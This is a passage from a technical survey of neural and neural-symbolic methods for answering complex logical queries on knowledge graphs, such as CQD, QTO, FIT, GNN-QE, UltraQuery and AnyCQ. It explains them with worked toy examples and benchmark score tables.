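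score(T) = max over V₁, V₂ of [winner(Orion, V₁) ⊤ employer(V₁, V₂) ⊤ city(V₂, T)].

Here winner(Orion, V₁) is the predictor's score for that link. The symbol ⊤ is a t-norm, a function that replaces "and" when truth values lie between 0 and 1. Arakelyan and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, and for each query type kept whichever worked better on validation queries. A matching function replaces "or". When the t-norm is the product, "x or y" has the value 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), so two conditions with value 0.5 give 0.75.

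The maximum stands in for "there exists", so only the best route to an answer counts. A city with ten fairly plausible routes scores no higher than a city with one equally plausible route. Multiplying more numbers makes every score smaller, but this does no harm in itself because all candidates for a query have the same number of factors.

CQD needs far less training data than the embedding models. On FB15k, Arakelyan and colleagues counted about 960,000 training examples for single links, compared with 65 million when 2p, 3p, 2i and 3i queries are included.

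Finding the maximum is hard because a 3p query on FB15k-237 has about 210 million possible pairs of V₁ and V₂ for each candidate answer. CQD has two versions, which approximate the maximum in different ways.

The continuous version treats V₁, V₂ and T as free vectors and adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the score, usually in fewer than 300 iterations. It then substitutes each entity's vector for T and ranks the entities by the resulting score. The vectors for V₁ and V₂ need not match any real entity.

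The beam version works forward from the anchor. It scores every entity as a possible V₁ and keeps the k best, then does the same for V₂ from each of those, so the number of partial chains can grow by a factor of k at each step. Arakelyan and colleagues tried values of k from 4 to 256, and no query type took more than 50 milliseconds per query.

### A beam of two

Suppose the link predictor gives the made-up scores below, where Milan is a third city that hosts neither company. All other scores are close to zero.

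| Link to predict | Scores |
|---|---|
| Winner of the Orion Prize | Cara 0.95, Ada 0.80, Ben 0.70 |
| Employer of Cara | Northgate 0.60, Southgate 0.20 |
| Employer of Ada | Northgate 0.90, Southgate 0.10 |
| Employer of Ben | Southgate 0.90, Northgate 0.10 |
| City of Northgate | Leiden 0.95, Milan 0.30, Turin 0.10 |
| City of Southgate | Turin 0.90, Milan 0.20, Leiden 0.05 |

Every one of these rankings is correct. With a beam of two and the product as the t-norm, the search goes as follows:

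1. It keeps Cara (0.95) and Ada (0.80) and drops Ben (0.70), although Ben also won the prize.
2. It extends both chains. Ada–Northgate scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, Cara–Northgate 0.57, Cara–Southgate 0.19 and Ada–Southgate 0.08.
3. It scores the cities by their best chains. Leiden gets 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684, Milan gets 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216, and Turin gets 0.19 × 0.90 = 0.171.

Milan, a wrong answer, beats Turin because the search dropped Ben in step one and can't recover him in steps two and three. With a beam of three, the search would have kept Ben, and Turin would have scored 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.567, well ahead of Milan. The risk of dropping a needed entity is greatest when an anchor leads to many entities. For example, a beam of 256 can't hold the thousand people born in one country, even if the predictor ranks all of them first.

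Starting each step from a real entity's own vector prevents the cascading error that Guu and colleagues described, which may be why the beam version beat the continuous version on chains. On the original Query2Box queries for FB15k, the beam version placed 57.7 per cent of 3p answers in the top three, against 19.1 per cent for the continuous version. On FB15k-237 the figures were 22.1 and 13.1 per cent, and Query2Box scored 18.6 per cent.

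CQD does less well on Ren and Leskovec's newer queries. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) collects MRR scores for these queries. On FB15k-237, the beam version of CQD scored 46.7 on 1p, well above BetaE, but 8.0 on 3p, below BetaE's 10.0.

Because the beam version names its intermediate entities, a user can also see when a correct answer has a wrong derivation. One test query was for the international organisations that Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality belongs to. CQD's top four answers, which included NATO and the European Union, were all correct and received full marks on the benchmark, but Arakelyan and colleagues found that CQD had reached them through the wrong country.

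### Scores that do not compare across links

A link predictor learns to rank the answers for one entity and relation at a time, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for "winner" as for "expert". This is harmless in a 1p query, which uses only one relation, but it matters when a rule combines two relations.

Two candidates for the 2i query "which optics experts won the Orion Prize?" are Ben, who meets both conditions, and Cara, who won the prize but is not an expert in optics.

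| | winner | expert | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cara | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If nobody else scores above 0.4 on "winner", both rankings are correct, because the two winners lead on "winner" and Ben beats Cara on "expert". But Cara comes first overall, because 0.5 is the score of a true link in one column and a false link in the other. When the t-norm is the minimum, such a mismatch can cancel a condition altogether. If all the scores for one relation are lower than all the scores for another, the second relation has no effect on the result.

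Calibration means adjusting scores so that equal numbers stand for equal plausibility. Arakelyan and colleagues added a small calibration step to CQD and called the result CQD-A. It replaces each score x with

(1 + α)x + β,

where a small network computes α and β from the relation's vector. In the example, α = 1 and β = −0.8 for "expert" would leave Ben's 0.80 unchanged and lower Cara's 0.50 to 0.20. The products would then be 0.40 for Ben and 0.18 for Cara.

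CQD-A freezes the link predictor, which has 13 million parameters on FB15k-237, and trains about 4,000 new ones. It trains on only four query types: 2i, 3i, and their versions with one negated condition ("2in" and "3in"). None of the four has an intermediate entity, so training involves no search. Retraining the whole link predictor on complex queries instead made it much worse, with a 2i score of 22.8 against 34.5 for CQD-A in the same experiment. Arakelyan and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

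Calibration also lets CQD handle negation, which it could not do before. If a statement has truth value x, its negation has truth value 1 − x, which makes sense only if x is on an absolute scale.

How much CQD-A gains on other queries depends on which published scores for plain CQD one believes. Arakelyan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both credit a 2022 summary of CQD for their baselines, yet the figures differ:

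| MRR on FB15k-237 | 1p | 2p | 3p | 2i | 3i | 2i1p | 1p2i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQD, according to Arakelyan and colleagues | 46.7 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 31.2 | 40.6 | 18.7 | 21.2 |
| CQD, according to Yin and colleagues | 46.7 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 20.4 | 27.1 |
| CQD-A | 46.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 34.5 | 48.3 | 20.9 | 27.4 |

CQD-A does better than the first row on every query type except 1p, but it has almost no advantage over the second row except on 3p. The same is true on FB15k and NELL995. This is odd because CQD-A trains only on intersections, so it should help most on those queries.

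A wider beam might explain it. For CQD-A, Arakelyan and colleagues tried beams of 512 to 8,192, far wider than those in the 2020 paper, and truncation should hurt 3p queries most. CQD-A's 3p score also hardly depended on the amount of calibration data, and was still 11.2 after training on just 1,496 queries of type 2i. Comparing plain CQD and CQD-A with the same beam would show whether beam width is the reason, but the paper does not include that comparison.

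### QTO: an exact search on trees

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) showed in *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* that beam search is unnecessary for tree-shaped queries. Their method, QTO, keeps CQD's objective, with the product as the t-norm, and finds its true maximum.

**The score matrix.** For each relation, QTO builds a table with a row and a column for every entity. The entry in row h and column t is the truth value of r(h, t). QTO first applies a softmax to the link predictor's raw scores f, which turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. That would be too strict for a relation with several right answers, since four true links could score no more than 0.25 each on average. QTO therefore multiplies the row by N, the number of links of that type that the entity has in the training graph, or by 1 if it has none:

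r̂(h, t) = N · exp(f(h, t)) / Σₑ exp(f(h, e)).

**Known links.** QTO sets the entry for every training link to exactly 1 and caps all the others at 0.9999.

**The forward pass.** From the leaves of the operator tree up, QTO computes a fuzzy set for each variable, which is a list giving every entity a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For a projection, the membership of entity e is

T(e) = max over e′ of [T(e′) · r(e′, e)],

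where e′ runs over all the entities in the previous set. For an intersection, QTO multiplies the sets entity by entity.

In its **backward pass**, QTO starts from any answer, finds the entity e′ that gave the maximum, and repeats this step down to the anchors. This recovers the best chain behind that answer.

We can run this on the Orion Prize query with the same made-up scores, except that three links now have the value 1 because they are in the training graph. These are Cara's prize, Ada's job at Northgate and Northgate's location in Leiden.

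| Variable | Membership |
|---|---|
| V₁ (winner) | Cara 1.00, Ada 0.80, Ben 0.70 |
| V₂ (employer) | Northgate 0.80 via Ada, Southgate 0.63 via Ben |
| T (city) | Leiden 0.80 via Northgate, Turin 0.567 via Southgate, Milan 0.24 via Northgate |

Turin now beats Milan. The backward pass from Turin leads to Southgate and then to Ben, the winner that the beam of two dropped.

QTO finds the exact answer without listing the full chains. The best route to Southgate doesn't depend on which city comes next, because the remaining factor multiplies the score of every chain through Southgate equally. QTO can therefore store only the best route's score for Southgate and discard the other routes. This works for any tree-shaped query, because a branch affects the rest of the query only through the variable where it joins.

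QTO's matrices need a lot of memory. For FB15k-237, they have about 50 billion possible entries even before adding the inverse of each relation. QTO therefore discards values below a threshold. A threshold of 0.0002 keeps only 1 per cent of the entries, and the matrices then occupy 20 gigabytes. Raising the threshold to 0.001 reduces this to 817 megabytes and lowers the average score only from 33.5 to 33.1. Computing the matrices takes 7 minutes for FB15k-237 and 7 hours for NELL995. After that, QTO answers a 3p query in 13.6 milliseconds, compared with 37.6 for CQD on the same hardware.

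### What exact search does and does not fix

QTO always ranks trivial answers first, because a chain of training links scores 1 and anything else scores less. CQD doesn't always do so, because it estimates scores even for links it saw in training. On FB15k-237, Bai and colleagues found that CQD ranked trivial answers first 78.2 per cent of the time for 1p but only 37.8 per cent for 3p. Missing links can't explain the drop, since these chains have none. As a rough guide, three independent steps that each succeed 78.2 per cent of the time would all succeed 47.8 per cent of the time. Accumulated error could therefore account for most of the drop, and the beam search is a plausible cause of the rest.

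On the standard test, which counts only answers that depend on a missing link, QTO scored 15.1 on 3p and CQD scored 8.0. Both used the same type of link predictor and scored 46.7 on 1p. The exact search, which Bai and colleagues credit for the improvement, can't be the whole explanation, because QTO also beat CQD by 7.5 points on 2i and 10.6 on 3i, which have no intermediate entities to search for. Those gains must come from the rescaled scores and the look-up of known links, which presumably help on 3p too. Gregucci and colleagues later added the same look-up to CQD and called the result CQD-Hybrid.

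Bai and colleagues also ran QTO with several link predictors on FB15k-237, holding the rule and the search fixed:

| Link predictor | 1p | 2p | 3p | 3p as share of 1p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 43.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 22% |
| RotatE | 43.8 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 22% |
| ComplEx | 46.7 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 32% |
| ComplEx, also trained to predict relations | 49.0 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 43% |
| NBFNet, a graph neural network | 51.7 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 26% |

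Predictors with better single-link scores usually do better on chains, but NBFNet has the highest 1p score and only the third-highest 3p score. Training ComplEx to predict relations as well as entities raised its 1p score by 2.3 points and its 3p score by 6.1. So 1p accuracy does not determine how well a predictor's scores combine, even under a perfect search. Calibration is one possible reason, because the 1p score depends only on the order of the entities within each row of the matrix, while a chain multiplies the actual values.

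With the best predictor, the score hardly changes between 2p and 3p. This is weak evidence that QTO handles depth well, because most benchmark answers have only one missing link on their easiest route. The extra step is therefore often a look-up for QTO.

Missing links get much lower values than known ones. On FB15k-237, true links from outside the training graph had an average value of 0.19 in QTO's matrices, against 0.00001 for false links. A chain with one missing link and two known links would score 0.19, while a chain with three missing links would score 0.19³, or about 0.007. A wrong answer reached through two known links and a false third link would tie with the right answer on the all-missing chain if the false link had a value of only 0.007. The rule is correct for both chains, but the right answer has a much smaller margin over wrong ones when all three links are missing.

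Bai and colleagues used QTO's backward pass to check composition separately. For 3p answers on FB15k-237, they tested whether QTO's best chain for each answer was true in the full graph. The chain was true for 85.1 per cent of the correct answers that QTO ranked first, but for only 56.7 per cent of all correct answers.

### Cycles: FIT

QTO requires a tree. Some ordinary questions contain a cycle, such as "who graduated from the same institution as their spouse?":

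∃V₁, V₂. graduate(T, V₁) ∧ graduate(V₂, V₁) ∧ married(V₂, T)

The person, the institution and the spouse form a triangle, so the best value for each variable depends on the other two. To use QTO here, one has to split the institution into two variables, which changes the question to "who is a graduate and has a spouse who is a graduate?"

Map colouring shows why cycles are hard in general. Suppose a graph has three entities, red, green and blue, and a relation "differs from" that links each one to the other two. A map can then be written as a query with one variable for each country and one atom for each border. The query has an answer exactly when three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. Deciding this is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cyclic queries would give a fast method for every other NP-complete problem. If the borders form a tree, colouring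 is easy, because one can start at any country and work outwards, giving each new country a different colour from the neighbour already coloured.

Yin and colleagues extended QTO to cycles with a method called FIT. It simplifies the query one piece at a time:

1. Remove each anchor and pass its effect on to the variables connected to it.
2. Remove each variable that connects to only one other, as in QTO's forward pass.
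3. If a cycle remains, pick one of its variables, try candidate values in turn, and treat each one as a new anchor.

In the example, fixing the institution as Leiden University leaves the tree-shaped query "who graduated from Leiden and is married to a Leiden graduate?" FIT solves it, moves on to the next institution and keeps the best score for each person. To save time, it tries only the candidates with a membership of exactly 1 and the ten most plausible others. Without that limit, the running time can grow as |E|ⁿ for |E| entities and n variables.

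On tree-shaped queries, FIT can be set up to give the same results as QTO, and Yin and colleagues found no difference on any of thirteen query types. With CQD's trained link predictor, FIT scored 12.8 on 3p for FB15k-237, well above CQD but below the 15.1 that Bai and colleagues reported for a similar set-up. On "3c", a query type with a cycle, FIT scored 39.4 on FB15k-237 and 63.8 on FB15k. QTO with the split variables answers a slightly different question, which lowered its score only a little on FB15k-237, to 38.3, but much more on FB15k, to 53.3.

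### Cutting the cost: NLISA

QTO and FIT compare every entity with every other, so ten times as many entities can mean a hundred times as much work. Fei, Wang and colleagues reduced this work in *Efficient and Scalable Neural-Symbolic Search for Complex Query Answering* (2026) with NLISA, a method that shortlists candidate entities for each variable before the search begins.

NLISA's shortlist resembles CQD's beam, but CQD keeps the entities that score best on the link just followed, while NLISA chooses entities based on all the relations around a variable. In the Orion Prize query, V₂ must be something that employs people and has a city, so companies and universities stay on the list and people are removed. This local version does not take into account the specific entities in the query. A global version uses the whole query and a trained query-embedding model to shortlist the answers.

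For queries with cycles, NLISA replaces FIT's enumeration with a greedy search. For each candidate answer, it assigns the other variables one at a time, starting with those nearest to the answer. It gives each variable the value that best fits its immediate neighbours and never revisits the choice. This is fast, but it can miss the best combination of values.

Fei and colleagues compared speed and accuracy on tree-shaped queries:

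| Graph | Entities | Shortlist | FIT: queries per second | MRR | NLISA, local: queries per second | MRR | NLISA, global: queries per second | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 2,000 | 31 | 23.1 | 115 | 21.2 | 86 | 22.8 |
| NELL995 | 63,361 | 6,000 | 3 | 27.2 | 35 | 27.0 | 20 | 27.3 |
| FB400K | 409,829 | 8,000 | out of memory | – | 8.2 | 58.9 | not run | – |

FB400K is a larger subset of Freebase with its own queries, so its scores are not comparable with those on the other datasets. Its shortlist covers only 2 per cent of the entities. On the cyclic 3c queries for FB15k-237, the global version scored 36.0 and FIT scored 39.4. Fei and colleagues warn that current benchmarks contain mostly short cycles, and that longer or overlapping cycles may need larger shortlists or a better search.

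Discarding most of the graph sometimes raised accuracy. On FB15k queries with negation, the global version averaged 41.3, compared with 35.5 for FIT. Almost every entity satisfies a condition such as "not an expert in optics", and the shortlist removes many entities that have little to do with the rest of the query.

### Measuring what each prediction contributes: CQD-SHAP

When CQD ranks an answer highly, the score doesn't show which predicted links raised its rank. Abbasi and Heindorf (2025), in *CQD-SHAP*, measure each atom's contribution by answering the query several times, each time using the link predictor for some atoms and only graph look-up for the rest. They then calculate each atom's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, to divide the gain fairly among the atoms. The gain is the number of places the answer rises in the ranking.

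Take the 2p query "where do winners of the Orion Prize work?" and the answer Southgate. The graph lacks both Ben's prize and Ben's job there. Two atoms allow four runs, for which we can make up some ranks:

| Atoms that use the link predictor | Rank of Southgate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 501 | 0 |
| "winner" only | 501 | 0 |
| "employer" only | 201 | 300 |
| Both | 1 | 500 |

Predicting winners alone gains nothing, because the graph records no employee of Southgate. Predicting employers alone gains 300 places, because Cara is a known winner and could plausibly work there. An atom's Shapley value is its average gain over all the orders in which the atoms can switch from look-up to prediction. "Winner" gains 0 places if it switches first and 500 − 300 = 200 if it switches second, so its value is 100. "Employer" gains 300 if it switches first and 500 if it switches second,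 so its value is 400. The two values add up to the full gain of 500, as Shapley values always do.

The 200 places that "winner" gains only after "employer" has switched show that the two predictions depend on each other, which testing each atom alone would have missed. The number of runs doubles with every atom, from four for 2p to eight for 3p, which is manageable for benchmark queries. One drawback of counting places is that a rise from rank 501 to 201 counts 150 times as much as a rise from 3 to 1, although the second improves the MRR far more.

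## Running the query with a graph neural network: GNN-QE, UltraQuery and AnyCQ

QTO keeps a score for every entity at every step, but its predictor is trained only on single links. Query-embedding models are trained on whole queries, but they compress each intermediate set of entities into a single embedding. A third family of models keeps all the scores and is also trained on whole queries. If either shortcoming were the main cause of the drop in accuracy with depth, this family should do much better on chain queries.

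*Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced GNN-QE, which answers queries with a graph neural network. Such a network gives each entity a vector and updates it in rounds, called layers, using the vectors of the entity's neighbours.

Like QTO, GNN-QE represents every set as a fuzzy set, where xᵥ is the degree to which entity v belongs to the set. It uses CQD's product rules for "and" and "or", and 1 − xᵥ for "not".

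All the learning is in the projection, which has three steps:

1. **Start.** Each entity v receives the vector xᵥq, where q is a learned vector for the relation to be projected.
2. **Pass messages.** Along every link (z, r, v) in the graph, z sends v the message h_z ⊙ (Wᵣq + bᵣ). Here h_z is z's current vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and Wᵣ and bᵣ are learned for relation r. Each entity combines its incoming messages into a new vector. GNN-QE does this four times, on a graph that also contains a reversed copy of every link.
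3. **Read out.** A small neural network turns each entity's final vector into a score between 0 and 1.

The multiplier Wᵣq + bᵣ depends on both the link's relation and the relation in the query. A "colleague" link can therefore have a large effect in a search for employers and very little in a search for birthplaces. GNN-QE has no parameters for individual entities, so it can handle entities that were not in its training graph.

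### One projection on five entities

Suppose the winners of the Orion Prize form a fuzzy set with Ada at 0.8 and Ben at 0.7, and the next step is to find their employers. The other entities are Northgate, Southgate and Ben's colleague Dan. The graph contains the links Ada → Northgate (employer), Dan → Southgate (employer) and Ben → Dan (colleague). Ben also works at Southgate, but that link is missing.

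In this simplified version, vectors have two numbers and q is (1, 1). An "employer" link multiplies a vector by (1, 0) and a "colleague" link by (0.5, 0.5). Reversed links carry no messages. An entity's new vector is its starting vector plus its incoming messages. The final score is the first number minus the second.

| Entity | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
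| Ada | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 |
| Ben | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 |
| Dan | (0, 0) | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.35) | 0 |
| Northgate | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| Southgate | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.35, 0) | 0.35 |

Northgate's score comes from a known link, and Southgate's comes from a guess, made over two rounds, that Ben works where his colleague does. The second number records whether a signal has crossed an "employer" link, so Dan, who is not an employer, scores zero.

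Because messages add up, a second winner at Northgate would raise its score further. In QTO, only the best route counts.

### Hiding links during training

The training queries come from the training graph, so every training answer can be reached through links already in that graph. A network can therefore get a perfect training score just by looking up those links. This happened when Zhu and colleagues trained GNN-QE on the whole graph. Its training MRR reached 100 per cent, but it did badly on validation queries, which depend on links missing from that graph.

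Their remedy, traversal dropout, finds the links that a training query uses and hides each one with probability p. If it hides Ada's link to Northgate, the network has to find Northgate through other evidence. The best value of p was 0.25. Hiding every link was worse, because the graph contains many of the links in the validation queries, and the network should look those up. The best p therefore probably depends on how many of the links in the test queries are missing from the graph.

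During training on chains, the signal for the early projections was very noisy, so Zhu and colleagues discarded it and updated the network only from the last projection. A 3p query therefore trains GNN-QE to continue from an imperfect fuzzy set, but not to adjust an early step to improve a later one.

### GNN-QE's scores by depth

These are MRR scores on Ren and Leskovec's queries:

| Graph | Model | 1p | 2p | 3p | 3p as share of 1p | 3i | 2i1p |
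|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | ConE | 41.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 26% | 47.3 | 14.0 |
| FB15k-237 | GNN-QE | 42.8 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 28% | 54.1 | 18.9 |
| NELL995 | ConE | 53.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 26% | 50.8 | 17.5 |
| NELL995 | GNN-QE | 53.3 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 28% | 52.5 | 18.9 |
| FB15k | ConE | 73.3 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 40% | 73.7 | 35.7 |
| FB15k | CQD (beam) | 89.2 | 54.3 | 28.6 | 32% | 78.3 | 67.7 |
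| FB15k | GNN-QE | 88.5 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 66% | 83.5 | 70.4 |

On FB15k-237 and NELL995, GNN-QE loses accuracy with depth almost as fast as ConE does. Its small lead over ConE on chains may not be reliable, because *Neural-Symbolic Logic Query Answering in Non-Euclidean Space* (Liu, 2026) lists lower FB15k-237 scores for GNN-QE, 12.1 on 2p and 10.2 on 3p, which would put it behind ConE.

Zhu and colleagues credit GNN-QE's gains to fuzzy sets, which can hold many scattered entities. Their experiments support this only for negation. When they kept the fuzzy sets but used an older graph network, RGCN, for projection, the average score over nine query types without negation was 20.9, the same as BetaE's. With NBFNet's design, it was 26.8. On queries with negation, the RGCN version scored 7.3, compared with 5.5 for BetaE. For most query types, the better projection seems to matter more than the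 better representation of sets.

QTO with NBFNet scored higher than GNN-QE on both 1p and 3p queries on FB15k-237, even though it was trained only on single links and GNN-QE was trained on whole queries. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because QTO also looks up known links and runs NBFNet from one entity at a time.

On FB15k, by contrast, GNN-QE keeps two-thirds of its 1p score at depth three. *Neural-Symbolic Message Passing with Dynamic Pruning* (2025) leaves this graph out because of "major test leakage". Many of the graph's test links are training links in reverse, so high scores on it are poor evidence that a model can infer new facts. They do show how well a model chains links when the missing ones are easy to predict. GNN-QE then stays fairly accurate on longer chains, but CQD does not, even though its 1p score is slightly higher, so predicting single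 links accurately is not enough to answer longer chains well.

GNN-QE's intermediate sets also show where individual queries fail. One FB15k-237 test query was for teams that play a sport included in an Olympics in which Greece took part. GNN-QE ranked the 2010 Winter Olympics first among the games and ice hockey first among the sports, although both steps required inferring a missing link. It then ranked the Florida Panthers, an ice hockey team and a correct answer, 433rd.

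It is much better at estimating how many answers a query has than at ranking them. The estimate is the sum of all scores above 0.5, and its rank correlation with the true number was 0.95 for 1p and 2p and 0.90 for 3p. These counts include answers that look-up can find, which the MRR excludes.

### UltraQuery: moving to a new graph

GNN-QE learns a vector for each relation, so it can't run on a graph with new relations. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-shot Logical Query Reasoning*, Galkin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction with UltraQuery, which computes the relation vectors from the structure of whatever graph it is given.

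It first builds a second graph in which each node is a relation. Two relations are connected if they share an entity, and the connection has one of four types, depending on whether the entity is at the head or tail of each link. For example, Ada is at the tail of a "winner" link and the head of an "employer" link, so "winner" and "employer" have a tail-to-head connection. A graph network runs on this relation graph, starting from the relation in the query, and produces a vector for every relation. A second network then uses those vectors to run a projection on the entities, much as GNN-QE does.

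The four connection types exist in any knowledge graph, so the learned parameters carry over to new graphs. UltraQuery has 177,000 parameters, while QTO has 30 million on FB15k-237.

Galkin and colleagues trained UltraQuery on FB15k-237 queries and tested it on 23 data sets. Its average MRR on queries without negation was 30.9, against 19.6 for the best available baselines. Most of that lead comes from 11 data sets whose entities and relations were absent from its training data. No other trained model could run on those, so the baseline was a simple rule that doesn't use the query's starting entity. UltraQuery scored 28.0 on them, and the rule scored 1.4.

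UltraQuery's results against trained competitors are mixed. On NELL995, UltraQuery scored 22.6 and QTO 32.9. On nine data sets with new entities but familiar relations, UltraQuery averaged 31.2 and GNN-QE 32.8. GNN-QE scored higher when the test graph was only slightly larger than its training graph, and UltraQuery scored higher when the test graph was several times larger.

### Many starting nodes

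UltraQuery initializes its projection operator from ULTRA, a link predictor pretrained on single links, where every example starts from one entity. In a chain of projections, only the first starts from one entity. The second receives a fuzzy set in which hundreds of entities may have scores above zero, and all of them send messages at once.

This can go wrong in the five-entity example if we add 20 people who all work at Eastgate and almost certainly did not win the prize, each with a score of 0.1. Their messages add up to 20 × 0.1 = 2, so Eastgate scores higher than Northgate, which gets 0.8 from Ada. Pretraining starts from single entities, so it never includes a case where many low scores add up like this.

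Galkin and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps the pretrained network frozen and sets low intermediate scores to zero, usually those below 0.8. This would silence the 20 people at Eastgate, but it would also remove Ben, a real winner with a score of 0.7. The other remedy, used in the main version of UltraQuery, is to train the network further on complex queries. The average MRR scores over all 23 data sets were:

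| Version | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, all scores kept | 24.2 | 8.8 |
| Frozen, low scores removed | 27.9 | 10.7 |
| Trained on complex queries | 30.9 | 17.8 |

The first two rows use the same network, so the difference between them is good evidence that weak starting nodes do harm. Removing these nodes solves only part of the problem, because an intermediate set may also have many correct members, whose scores stay above the threshold.

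It is less clear why further training helps. The trained version was slightly worse than the frozen one on 1p and better on most other query types, with the clearest gains on intersections such as 3i, 2in and 3in. But every projection in those queries starts from a single anchor, so the problem of many starting nodes does not arise. Better calibration is a more likely reason, as with CQD-A. On NELL995, further training lowered the average on queries without negation from 24.9 to 22.6.

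### Passing messages along the query

*Logical Message Passing Networks with One-hop Inference on Atomic Formulas* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) also uses message passing, but its model, LMPNN, runs it on a graph of the query itself. The nodes are the query's anchors and variables, and the edges are its atoms, so a 3p query is a chain of four nodes. LMPNN gives each node a single vector, so it has the same compression problem as the query-embedding models.

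In each layer of LMPNN, every node receives a message from each neighbour. The message is the vector that would make the atom between them most plausible according to a pretrained ComplEx model. The node adds these messages to a small share of its own previous vector and passes the sum through a neural network. After the last layer, LMPNN ranks entities by how closely their vectors match the target node's.

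Information crosses one atom per layer, so the anchor of a 3p query cannot affect the target in fewer than three layers. Wang and colleagues set the number of layers to the largest distance between an anchor and the target, then varied it on FB15k-237, always keeping at least one layer:

| Layers | 1p | 2p | 3p | 2i | 2i1p | 1p2i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One too few | 45.5 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 34.1 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
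| Equal to the distance | 45.9 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 34.8 | 17.6 | 22.7 |
| One extra | 45.3 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 33.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| Three extra | 45.4 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 32.4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |

In the top row, LMPNN uses two layers on a 3p query, so the target receives information about the last two relations but not about the anchor or the first relation. For "in which cities do winners of the Orion Prize work?", LMPNN would be looking for cities where somebody's employer is located, with no information about the prize. It still scores 7.8, which is three-quarters of its full score and more than Query2Box's 6.8. A good part of the 3p score may therefore come from finding entities of the right kind rather than following the chain from its start.

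A fixed number of layers limits the query depth LMPNN can handle. But all its layers share the same neural network, so a user can add layers for a longer query without adding parameters. In GNN-QE, the number of layers instead sets how far each projection can search the graph for evidence, and the model handles deeper queries by running more projections.

*Conditional Logical Message Passing Transformer for Complex Query Answering* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) revises LMPNN in two ways to produce CLMPT. LMPNN sends messages to the anchors as well as the variables and overwrites the anchors' vectors, although the anchors are known entities. CLMPT updates only the variables, which reduced computation without lowering accuracy. It also replaces the plain sum of messages with a transformer, which can weight each message according to the others. Information still crosses at most one atom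 per layer.

### AnyCQ: queries with up to 20 terms

All the models above were tested on queries with at most three links. In *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query*, Olejniczak, Galkin and colleagues (2024) trained their model, AnyCQ, on queries with at most three variables and tested it on queries with 12 to 20 terms, many of which contain several cycles. The results show the effect of query size more than depth, because a cyclic query has no single chain whose length gives its depth.

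AnyCQ assigns one entity to each variable, rather than computing a set of entities for each. It then checks which atoms hold and revises the assignment, up to 200 times on large queries. A graph network proposes each revision using two kinds of yes-or-no labels from a link predictor. One shows whether an entity could satisfy an atom for some choice of the other variables. The other shows whether switching one variable to that entity would satisfy the atom with the other variables unchanged. Olejniczak and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding each assignment that improved on the best so far.

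The score of a guess is the score of its least plausible atom. Using the minimum instead of the product matters for large queries, because ten atoms that each score 0.9 have a product of only 0.35 but a minimum of 0.9.

One test was to decide whether a given entity is an answer. The measure was F1, which combines precision (how many "yes" decisions are right) with recall (how many correct answers get a "yes"). The baseline, an SQL database engine, uses only known links and has a limit of 60 seconds. The scores on FB15k-237 were as follows, where the three "hub" sets contain the large queries:

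| Method | 2p | 3p | 3-hub | 4-hub | 5-hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL look-up | 66.0 | 61.7 | 37.0 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| GNN-QE | 77.1 | 73.5 | – | – | – |
| AnyCQ with NBFNet | 75.8 | 71.3 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 51.9 |
| AnyCQ with a perfect link predictor | 100 | 99.9 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 93.8 |

AnyCQ clearly beats look-up, but on every large set it scores below the 66.7 that a program would get by always answering "yes", since half the candidates are correct. Some correct answers also don't depend on missing links, so the small drop from 2p to 3p is hard to compare with the drop in MRR.

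A second test required the model to produce an answer or report that none exists, which is harder to pass by guessing. Olejniczak and colleagues split the results by whether the known links were enough to answer the query. On FB15k-237, AnyCQ's F1 was 79 to 89 when they were, and 14 to 21 when every answer needed a missing link. SQL scored zero on the queries that needed a missing link.

The bottom row of the table shows how well AnyCQ searches when link prediction is perfect. The perfect predictor gives every true link a score of 1 and every false link 0, so AnyCQ can't accept a wrong answer, and its remaining errors are all correct answers that the search failed to find. These errors lower its score by 6 to 9 points on the large queries, whereas replacing the perfect predictor with NBFNet lowers it by about 40. The search therefore extends well from three variables to a dozen or more. This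 is productivity in Hupkes and colleagues' sense, though only for the search, since the rule that combines the atoms is fixed. Training was essential to the search, as random guessing scored zero on every large set.

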